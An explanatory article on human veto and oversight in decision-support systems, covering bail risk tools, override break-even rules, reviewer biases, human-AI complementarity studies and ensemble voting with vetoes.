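# Human veto in decision-support systems: uncertainty displays, ensemble voting and the limits of keeping a human in the loop

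## How systems that advise and people who decide fit together

A decision-support system is software that takes the facts of a case and proposes what to do about it. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, hospitals to read scans, welfare agencies to look for fraud, and courts to help decide who waits for trial at home. In most of these places, a judge, doctor or case officer sees the system's recommendation and may refuse it. This power is loosely called a human veto, and it exists mainly to catch the machine's mistakes. Whether it does so depends a good deal on where in the process the person comes in and what the rules allow that person to change.

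### One bail case, link by link

Bail is a convenient example because the makers of one American tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), publish how it works. The PSA estimates how likely an arrested person is to return to court and avoid a new arrest if a judge releases them before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013, and the initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research now supports the courts that use it.

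The chain starts with data. Arnold Ventures assembled records of 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but researchers could use only about half of them. In the rest, the records had gaps or the defendant had stayed in jail, so researchers couldn't observe whether the defendant would have missed a hearing if released. Statisticians call this second problem the selective labels problem, because the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. If judges released people partly for reasons missing from the records, such as a parent's presence in court, then the released defendants were safer than jailed defendants with the same record, and a tool built on the released group will understate the risk of the jailed group.

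Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that nine factors are then used to score three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. Under the point tables in the organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a man's new-arrest score gets one point for a misdemeanour conviction, one for a single missed hearing in the past two years and two for a past sentence to jail. A conversion table turns his total into a number from 1 to 6. If the missed hearing belongs to another man with the same name, the total is one point too high. A 4 means more risk than a 2, but the number is not a probability and does not by itself show how often people with a 4 get arrested.

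The violence score, which goes up to seven points, shows the effect of a threshold. A defendant with three points or fewer gets no warning, while one with four or more gets a "violence flag". A single point can therefore determine whether a defendant is flagged, and the flag doesn't distinguish four points from seven.

Each locality draws up its own Release Conditions Matrix to turn scores into a recommendation. The organisation's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid that pairs the scores for missed hearings and new arrests with a presumptive level of release, plus a table of the conditions for each level. The grid does not include detention, because the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release. Local officials choose where each level begins, so the same person may face light supervision in one county and close supervision in the next. People may therefore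 mistake a policy choice for a statistical finding.

The person deciding then has to see the recommendation. Under the *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must show the result on every factor and keep the three scores separate, and staff may not calculate scores by hand. Displays can also fail for simpler reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of people placed inside automated processes, recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A notice on the bridge showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one had control.

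The judge is the reviewer here, and California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that a judge will always make the final decision. According to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the judge considers the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's circumstances as well as the recommendation. A hurried judge may still depart from the recommendation on a hunch or adopt it without checking it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. A sensible decision can also fail if the judge orders supervision that the county has no staff to provide.

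Outcome and feedback come last. The *PSA Research Summary* (2021) counts a failure to appear when a person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and it counts a new arrest when police arrest the person during release. Both are imperfect proxies for what the court cares about, since the arrest of an innocent person counts as a failure and a burglary by someone who is never caught counts as a success. The court's release conditions also make the feedback harder to interpret. When a defendant under close supervision returns for trial, nobody can tell from his case alone whether the supervision worked or was unnecessary.

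### Two kinds of error and two kinds of power

In a false positive, the system predicts an event that would not have happened, for example when the tool marks as dangerous a defendant who would have harmed no one. In a false negative, the system fails to predict an event that does happen, for example when a defendant the tool did not flag commits an assault. "Positive" here means only that the system predicts the event.

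Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose 100 defendants each have three points on the violence scale, and ten of them would face a new arrest for violence if released. With the cut-off at four, none gets a flag, and the court has ten false negatives. With the cut-off at three, all of them get one, and the court has ninety false positives instead. Crootof and colleagues describe the same trade-off in medicine, where a program that finds more cancerous lesions in skin photographs will typically also flag more harmless ones. Better data can reduce both errors at once. But statistics cannot determine where to put the cut-off, because that depends on how many people a court is willing to restrict needlessly to prevent one assault.

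The bail judge can correct either type of error by easing or tightening the conditions that the matrix proposes. Any decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. A veto is narrower because its holder can block an action but cannot order one.

If an officer must approve each fraud charge that a welfare agency's system proposes, the officer can remove a false positive by blocking a charge against an honest claimant. But the officer never sees the frauds that the system missed, so those false negatives remain, and each sound charge the officer blocks adds another. This kind of veto suits an agency that mainly wants to avoid wrongful accusations, but doesn't help one that mainly wants to avoid missing fraud.

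Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody monitored and, if no reply came, began to take money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent, against 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The two figures do not establish that human review caused the lower error rate, since the cases that people reviewed may have been stronger or weaker from the start. Either way, human review was a poor safeguard if over two-fifths of accusations were still false after it.

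### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle from data to action and back to data. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish three positions and identify the typical failure of each.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Usual failure |
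|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each case | No decision takes effect | Approval turns into routine when cases pile up |
| On the loop | Monitors and intervenes in exceptions | The system's action goes ahead | Attention fades, or alerts become too many to heed |
| Over the loop | Sets goals and reviews totals | The system continues on its existing settings | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

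The most useful test of which arrangement is in place is what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. With a person in the loop, the process yields no decision until that person acts, whereas with a person on the loop, it runs by itself unless the person redirects it. The two are only one step apart on an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the human a different kind of role.

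The bail judge is in the loop, because no release order exists until the judge signs it. If the county instead released everyone with the lowest scores at six o'clock unless a duty judge objected, the same judge with the same screen would be on the loop, holding a veto with a deadline. On a busy evening, the old rule keeps people in jail who should be at home, while the new one would release people whose cases nobody has reviewed. Officials who revise the matrix once a year after reading the county's figures are over the loop.

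A person can be a gate, whose approval a decision requires, without checking the decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies Baum and Laux's distinction and concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A mandatory signature still counts as keeping a human "in the loop", however little thought the signer gives it.

The terms for human oversight are not settled, and some uses conflict. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which draws on European Union guidance from 2019, adds a "human in command" with ultimate authority over the system and reserves "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems. The phrase "human in the loop" in a policy may therefore mean several things, and a reader has to check who can stop what, and by when. Practice is also changing. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy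 systems* (2026) said human approval is the default today, and many expected a shift towards monitoring as confidence in the systems grows.

### Why a person has the last word

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person in an automated process, including slowing the process down and protecting jobs. Three of the nine matter most in decision support.

The first is that people catch errors. In principle, two numbers can measure this. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Both require someone to find out afterwards which recommendations were right. A biopsy can settle that for a suspicious scan. The selective labels problem makes this harder in bail decisions, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done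 if released.

People also have information about a case that the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of an operation assuming that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong for that patient, even if it is good on average, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. Researchers can measure part of this benefit by comparing reviewers' judgments of similar cases with and without the extra information. The benefit is harder to measure in daily work, where a reviewer's stated reason for an adjustment may be a real fact about the case or a justification found afterwards. But if reviewers tailor every case, the institution loses the consistency for which it bought the system.

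The remaining reason for keeping a human in the loop is that someone should be answerable, able to give reasons and to face a complaint or a lawsuit. Error rates don't measure this. Answerability requires that the reviewer had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise, which an auditor can check. A reviewer who lacked these is what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for results they could not change. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider such arrangements especially worrying because they create an illusion of control.

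The reasons for human review can conflict. If a trial showed that reviewers make a system less accurate, a defender of human review could accept the result and still want a judge to sign the order. But the result would count heavily against a reviewer whose stated job is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend first that lawmakers state what the person is there to do, since otherwise nobody can assess whether the person is doing it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Their most demanding standard, which they call synergy, includes a person and a machine together doing better than either does alone, a result also known as complementarity.

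### From cockpit research to legal duties

Much of this thinking began in aviation and industrial control. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails.

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, Billings (1991) noted that crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground had fallen sharply since ground-proximity warnings were introduced in 1975. He also found a new type of accident. Before a Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, the crew had apparently not checked the aircraft's configuration for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. The warning had been installed as a backup but had become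 the primary safeguard. Billings held that the pilot must be in command, which requires the pilot to be involved and therefore informed. The automation must also be predictable enough for the pilot to notice when it goes wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which they attributed commonly to false alarms. They used "abuse" for automating a task without considering how the people left in charge would perform. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same decade, described experiments on automation bias. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), on air traffic control, still concluded that human judgement was necessary because no designer can foresee every situation.

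Lawmakers later adopted the same remedy. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions requires human involvement at its highest impact level, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Outside fields such as transport and nuclear power, Crootof and colleagues (2023) found almost no sign that lawmakers had used the research on human operators. The AI Act does draw on one finding from that research, that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the Act requires overseers to remain aware of this tendency.

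## When an override improves a decision and when it spoils one

In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. The machine's accuracy, the catch rate and the false override rate are therefore enough to work out whether a reviewer helps.

### The break-even rule

Let a be the share of cases in which the machine is right, C the catch rate and F the false override rate, and suppose for now that all errors cost the same. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer caught it. Adding the two gives

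final accuracy = a(1 − F) + (1 − a)C

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be a. The reviewer adds (1 − a)C in repaired errors and takes away aF in spoiled right answers, so review helps only if

C/F > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. If a machine is right nine times for each time it is wrong, its reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

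Suppose a reviewer overrides half of all wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases.

| Machine accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy | C/F needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 78% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 86% | 9 |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 89.6% | 99 |

The reviewer's own ratio is five in every row, which is high enough only for machines less than about 83 per cent accurate. With this reviewer, the final accuracy cannot rise above 90 per cent, however good the machine becomes.

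A reviewer who ignores the machine and decides with accuracy h has a catch rate of h and a false override rate of 1 − h, so review helps only if h is greater than the machine's accuracy, a. Reviewers who are less accurate than the machine can improve on its decisions only if they override it mainly when it is wrong.

An institution that cannot measure C and F can apply the same rule by checking whether more than half of all overrides are right. With the 90 per cent machine, the reviewer makes 140 overrides, of which only 50 are right. An auditor can calculate the share that were right from the overridden cases alone, where their outcomes are visible.

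Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply the same accounting to machines overriding machines. They gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three AI models, took the most frequent of 16 answers from each, and replaced it when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the further attempts were short programs that the model wrote, requiring five to agree fixed 2.81 errors per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67 right answers. Requiring six fixed 2.59 and spoiled none. The net gains are close, so the difference in spoiled answers would be barely noticeable from overall accuracy alone.

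Ma and Zhang also found that letting a stronger model override the weakest one raised the weakest model's accuracy at some settings, but the pair still did worse than the stronger model alone. They conclude that improving on the weaker model does not by itself justify combining the two. The same holds for a person and a machine, if the institution is free to let either decide alone.

The rule also applies to part of a caseload. Suppose the 90 per cent machine is 97.5 per cent accurate on 800 easy cases and only 60 per cent accurate on 200 hard ones. If the same reviewer sees just the hard cases, they fix 40 errors and spoil 12 right answers, and overall accuracy rises to 92.8 per cent, but this gain depends on somebody knowing which cases are hard. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the simplest version of the rule, that handing a group of cases to a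 reviewer raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate on that group than the machine is. In its environmental case study, the formula gave a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05 per cent, and the measured break-even point was between 90 and 95 per cent.

### When one error costs more than another

Few institutions treat false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses) as equally bad. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 scans. It flags 100 as suspicious, 70 of them wrongly, and clears 900, 30 of which show cancer, so its accuracy is again 90 per cent. Suppose also that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that the reviewer again corrects half of the machine's errors and overturns a tenth of its right answers, among both the flagged and the cleared scans.

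| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 30 | 70 | 90% | 370 |
| Reviewer can override both ways | 18 | 122 | 86% | 302 |
| Reviewer can only veto flags | 33 | 35 | 93.2% | 365 |
| Perfect veto over flags | 30 | 0 | 97% | 300 |

The reviewer with full powers makes the system less accurate but improves its decisions overall, because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer prevents 12 misses while adding 52 false alarms. The break-even ratio has to account for this difference in harm. For overriding a "no", it is the odds that the "no" is right, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The odds are 29 to 1 and the multiplier is one-tenth, so the reviewer needs a ratio of only 2.9. For overriding a "yes", the multiplier is ten, which raises the threshold from 0.43 to 4.3. This reviewer's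 ratio is five, which exceeds both thresholds.

In the veto rows, the reviewer can override in only one direction, so the 30 missed cancers stay missed however skilled the reviewer is. With a veto, an ordinary reviewer achieves their largest possible gain in accuracy but almost no reduction in harm. Even a flawless reviewer with a veto leaves about as much harm as a mediocre one who can override in both directions.

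Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to review figures that a machine has read from documents. If q is the probability that a figure is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the figure is still wrong after review, then review pays only when q < 1 − r − c/L. If a review costs £2, an error costs £100 and r is 3 per cent, a clerk should check every figure whose probability of being right is below 95 per cent. If an error costs only £20, the cut-off drops to 87 per cent. A single confidence threshold for all documents will therefore send some figures to review needlessly and miss others that should be checked.

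### Sensitivity and response bias

C and F usually move together, because a more suspicious reviewer catches more wrong recommendations but also spoils more right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two influences on C and F, sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells right advice from wrong, and response bias is how readily the reviewer accepts advice, whatever its quality. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

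One can picture each recommendation as leaving the reviewer with an impression of how sound it looks. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reviewer accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of right advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, describes where the cut-off lies. If HR is the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts, FAR the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts, and z a function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve, then

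d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

A negative c means that the reviewer accepts readily, a positive one that the reviewer tends to reject.

The reviewer in the first table accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the best cut-off in checking AI-assisted work. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as overriding a right one, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least a/(1 − a) times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where a is the machine's accuracy. On the bell-curve model, the reviewer's current cut-off is almost exactly the best one for the 70 per cent machine. For the 90 per cent machine, the reviewer should accept far more advice, catching only 14 per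 cent of errors and spoiling 0.9 per cent of right answers. This would raise accuracy from 86 to 90.6 per cent, which is only about half a point better than the machine alone.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Someone who overrides one recommendation in twenty at random also reduces accuracy from the machine's 90 per cent to 86 per cent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the machine cannot see whether a design has shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence.

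Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turned the theory into a formula for advice-taking. A person first forms a judgement, right with probability p<sub>H</sub>, and then sees the advice of a machine that is right with probability p<sub>AI</sub>. The model assumes that the two err independently and that nobody changes their mind when the machine agrees with them. Then

final accuracy = p<sub>H</sub>p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)p<sub>AI</sub>HR

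The first term covers cases where the person and the machine were both right. The second covers cases where the person was right, the machine was wrong and the person kept their own answer. The last covers cases where the person was wrong at first and then took the machine's correct advice.

HR and FAR have a narrower meaning here than in the example above, because they apply only where the person first disagreed with the machine. Someone who makes the same mistake as the machine has no conflicting advice to accept or reject. The catch rate is therefore 1 − FAR multiplied by the chance that the person was right at first, or C = p<sub>H</sub>(1 − FAR). Likewise, F = (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)(1 − HR), because a reviewer who spoils a right recommendation must have started out wrong and then rejected the machine's advice. Substituting these expressions into the formula gives the break-even equation.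 Under this model, C can never exceed p<sub>H</sub>, so a person who gets 60 per cent of cases right unaided will catch at most 60 per cent of the machine's errors.

Berger and colleagues estimated the rates from ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. They had gathered the data to test a procedure that keeps the person's vote independent of the machine's. The machines were right 77 per cent of the time. When people disagreed with the machine, they adopted its advice in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement arose, these averages imply that people caught about 45 per cent of the machines' errors and overrode about 18 per cent of their correct recommendations. The first rate is 2.5 times the second, but it must be more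 than 3.3 times the second for overrides to improve on a machine that is right 77 per cent of the time. On these figures, review would lower accuracy to 73 or 74 per cent, so people would have done better to accept every recommendation.

That estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages over very different tasks, and because for four of the datasets the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing people who saw advice with people who did not. The same averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also reluctant to take any. On average they relied on the machine too little, whereas the EU's AI Act warns about relying on it too much.

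### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

For overrides to correct as many decisions as they spoil, a reviewer must be 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one when the machine is 90 per cent accurate, and 99 times as likely when it is 99 per cent accurate. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, because people tend to miss things that seldom occur. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan. Making the target rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share of targets missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40.

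Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which the target appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of trials with searches in which it appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size may be inflated, since shifts were larger in smaller studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

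Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If inattention were the whole explanation, one would expect sensitivity to drop as well, but the pooled data do not clearly show this.

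People also miss rare targets outside the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, though hard-to-see targets probably account for part of that. It also describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect stubborn.

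A wrong recommendation from a good machine is a rare target, so the same thing probably happens to reviewers. The experiments are only an analogy, because the searchers were looking for objects, not checking advice. Part of the shift is also sensible, since a reviewer who wants the fewest total errors should override less as the machine gets better. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the cut-off that minimises total errors lets the reviewer with a d′ of 1.28 catch fewer than one in 500 of the machine's errors. That is useless to an institution that appointed the reviewer to stop the occasional disaster. Such an institution should state that a missed disaster is worse than a needless override, because the best cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is.

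According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further and further short of the best result. They can therefore catch fewer of the machine's errors and still override it too often when it is right.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but reduced its actual accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60, 50 and finally zero. With the 90 per cent system, participants scored 81 per cent, so their involvement lowered accuracy by nine points. As the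 system deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people in the study did unaided.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the final accuracy of 58 per cent is the share of bad recommendations that participants rejected. They followed bad advice in over two-fifths of cases, even though the researchers had put the sound and picture out of sync as a further clue. Only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. The sample was small, and real systems seldom collapse within 40 cases. A slower decline would presumably be harder to notice.

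### The rule against pooled experiments

Very few experiments report C and F, but many report how well people, machines and the two together perform. These results can show how often pairs achieve complementarity, which means beating both partners. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

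People and machine together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the machine, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when it was stronger. People made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems, so these results come close to testing the break-even rule. Their direction fits the rule, because a weak machine leaves people many errors to fix and few right answers to spoil.

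In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, human overrides lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, although the machine was 73 per cent accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the machine scored 69, which was worse than the machine alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the machine scored 90. To reach 90, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the machine's errors, and more if they also overrode any of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

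The type of task also mattered. Human-machine pairs showed a loss of 0.27 on decisions and a gain of 0.19 on creating content, though the gain is based on 34 results and could be chance. Neither explanations nor displays of the machine's confidence made a significant difference.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone, and on those the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps widely with the one around the 2024 figure of −0.23, so it would be rash to conclude from the larger shortfall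 that teamwork has deteriorated. The shortfall was 0.20 after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments.

People again gained most from the AI when it outperformed them. Results were also better, on both comparisons, when people and the AI handled different parts of the task instead of one checking the other. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. The researchers tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. Someone planning a review process might therefore treat dividing the task as promising but unproven.

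Results vary enormously around both averages, and over 90 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so neither −0.23 nor −0.35 predicts how a particular hospital or court will fare. Many of the generative AI studies also measured speed or creative quality, to which a rule about right and wrong answers does not directly apply. The comparison is also slightly biased against human-machine pairs, because the baseline is the better of two measured scores, and luck will have helped the higher one. This could exaggerate a small shortfall, but is unlikely to create one where the machine is far ahead.

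Another weakness of the newer analysis is that AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers with little human involvement. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system from another developer agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made on reading the full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. These results are reassuring about copying errors, but less so about eligible studies that the agents never found or misreadings that both systems share. The agreement with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, is probably the best reason to trust the overall finding.

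A more hopeful reading is that experimenters rarely give people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people got both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30, although the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain these results. Feedback may also do harm when errors are rare. In the visual search data, people who were told the right answer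 after every trial became even more reluctant to report a target, perhaps because they were so often told there was none.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had beaten both the model and unaided people on difficult questions. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, so skilful questioning probably wasn't what helped them. If participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, that would explain much of the gain. This strategy helps only as long as people know things that the model does not, and Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models improve.

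## Soft voting among models, and giving one voter a veto

The recommendation a reviewer sees often comes from several models, together called an ensemble. How an ensemble combines its members' outputs can change the recommendation even when the outputs stay the same. Some ensembles also give one or more members a veto.

### Counting labels or averaging scores

Suppose three models put the chance that a benefit claim is fraudulent at 0.45, 0.48 and 0.95, and the agency investigates any claim above 0.50. A hard vote converts each score to a "yes" or "no" and takes the most common label, which here is "no" by two to one. A soft vote averages the scores before applying the threshold. The average is 0.63, so the result is "yes". The results differ because converting the scores to labels discards the fact that two models were close to undecided and the third was nearly certain.

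This is an advantage only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 95 per cent of the claims scored at 0.95 are fraudulent. If only 55 per cent are, the third model should have given 0.55. The average would then be 0.49 and the answer "no". Poor calibration affects a hard vote less, since 0.55 and 0.95 both count as one vote for "yes". *DWT-Fusion* (2026), a method for detecting text written by AI, uses a separate sample of texts to put all the scores on a common scale before combining them in a soft vote.

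*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) compared several ways of combining models, and the sum rule, which is equivalent to averaging, did best. But averaging can also change the ensemble's choice in ways that would puzzle a reviewer. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) gives an example with three models and three possible labels, where the average scores are 0.400 for label 1 and 0.397 for label 2. If one model's score for label 2 rises from 0.34 to 0.36, the ensemble switches to label 2, although all three models rank the labels as before.

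Kedziora proves that such oddities are unavoidable when there are at least three labels and the models can produce any ranking. Any rule that lets more than one model affect the result will sometimes change its choice when no model has changed its ranking, go against a unanimous ranking, or change its choice because somebody removed a label it would never have chosen. A reviewer who asks why two similar cases received different recommendations may therefore find that no model changed its ranking between them.

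### Why the models have to fail differently

Kuncheva (2001), in *Combining classifiers*, divides a model's error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which depends on the data the model learned from. Averaging models with the same bias does not change that bias. If L models each have variance V and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/L]. This equals V/L when the errors are independent and V when the models are identical. With ρ at 0.5, an average of 15 models still has 53 per cent of the variance of one model, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 50 per cent.

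When AI models learn from similar material, their errors are far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Averaging would have shrunk their persistent errors by a factor of 3.87 if those errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it did not shrink them at all (a factor of 1.00). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5. At least one model answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

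Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to over 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Giving each model different evidence looks more promising. In *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, Madani, Georg and Ross trained separate classifiers on text, audio and video. At very high precision, such as 99 per cent, the combined classifiers could find substantially more true cases than a single classifier trained on all three.

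### Where a veto can sit

Suppose three models score the safety of a proposed drug dose at 0.92, 0.90 and 0.35. The mean is 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.70, but a rule that blocks any dose with a score below 0.40 would still stop it. Calibration matters even more with a veto than in a soft vote, because averaging dilutes one model's bad score, while under a veto that score can determine the outcome by itself.

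Some ways of combining scores already give extra weight to objections. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues call the minimum rule, which ranks labels by their lowest score, a "least objection" rule, and note that multiplying scores makes the result more sensitive to objection than to support. In Kuncheva's five-model example, the label with the highest average loses under both rules because one model gave it a score of zero.

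However, neither rule would stop the drug dose. The lowest score for "safe" is 0.35 and the lowest for "unsafe" is 0.08, so "safe" wins under the minimum rule. Multiplying the scores and rescaling them gives a 98 per cent chance that the dose is safe. If the third score were 0.001 instead of 0.35, that figure would fall to 9 per cent, so multiplication acts as a veto only when a model is almost certain that the dose is unsafe. An institution that wants to act on milder doubts needs an explicit rule.

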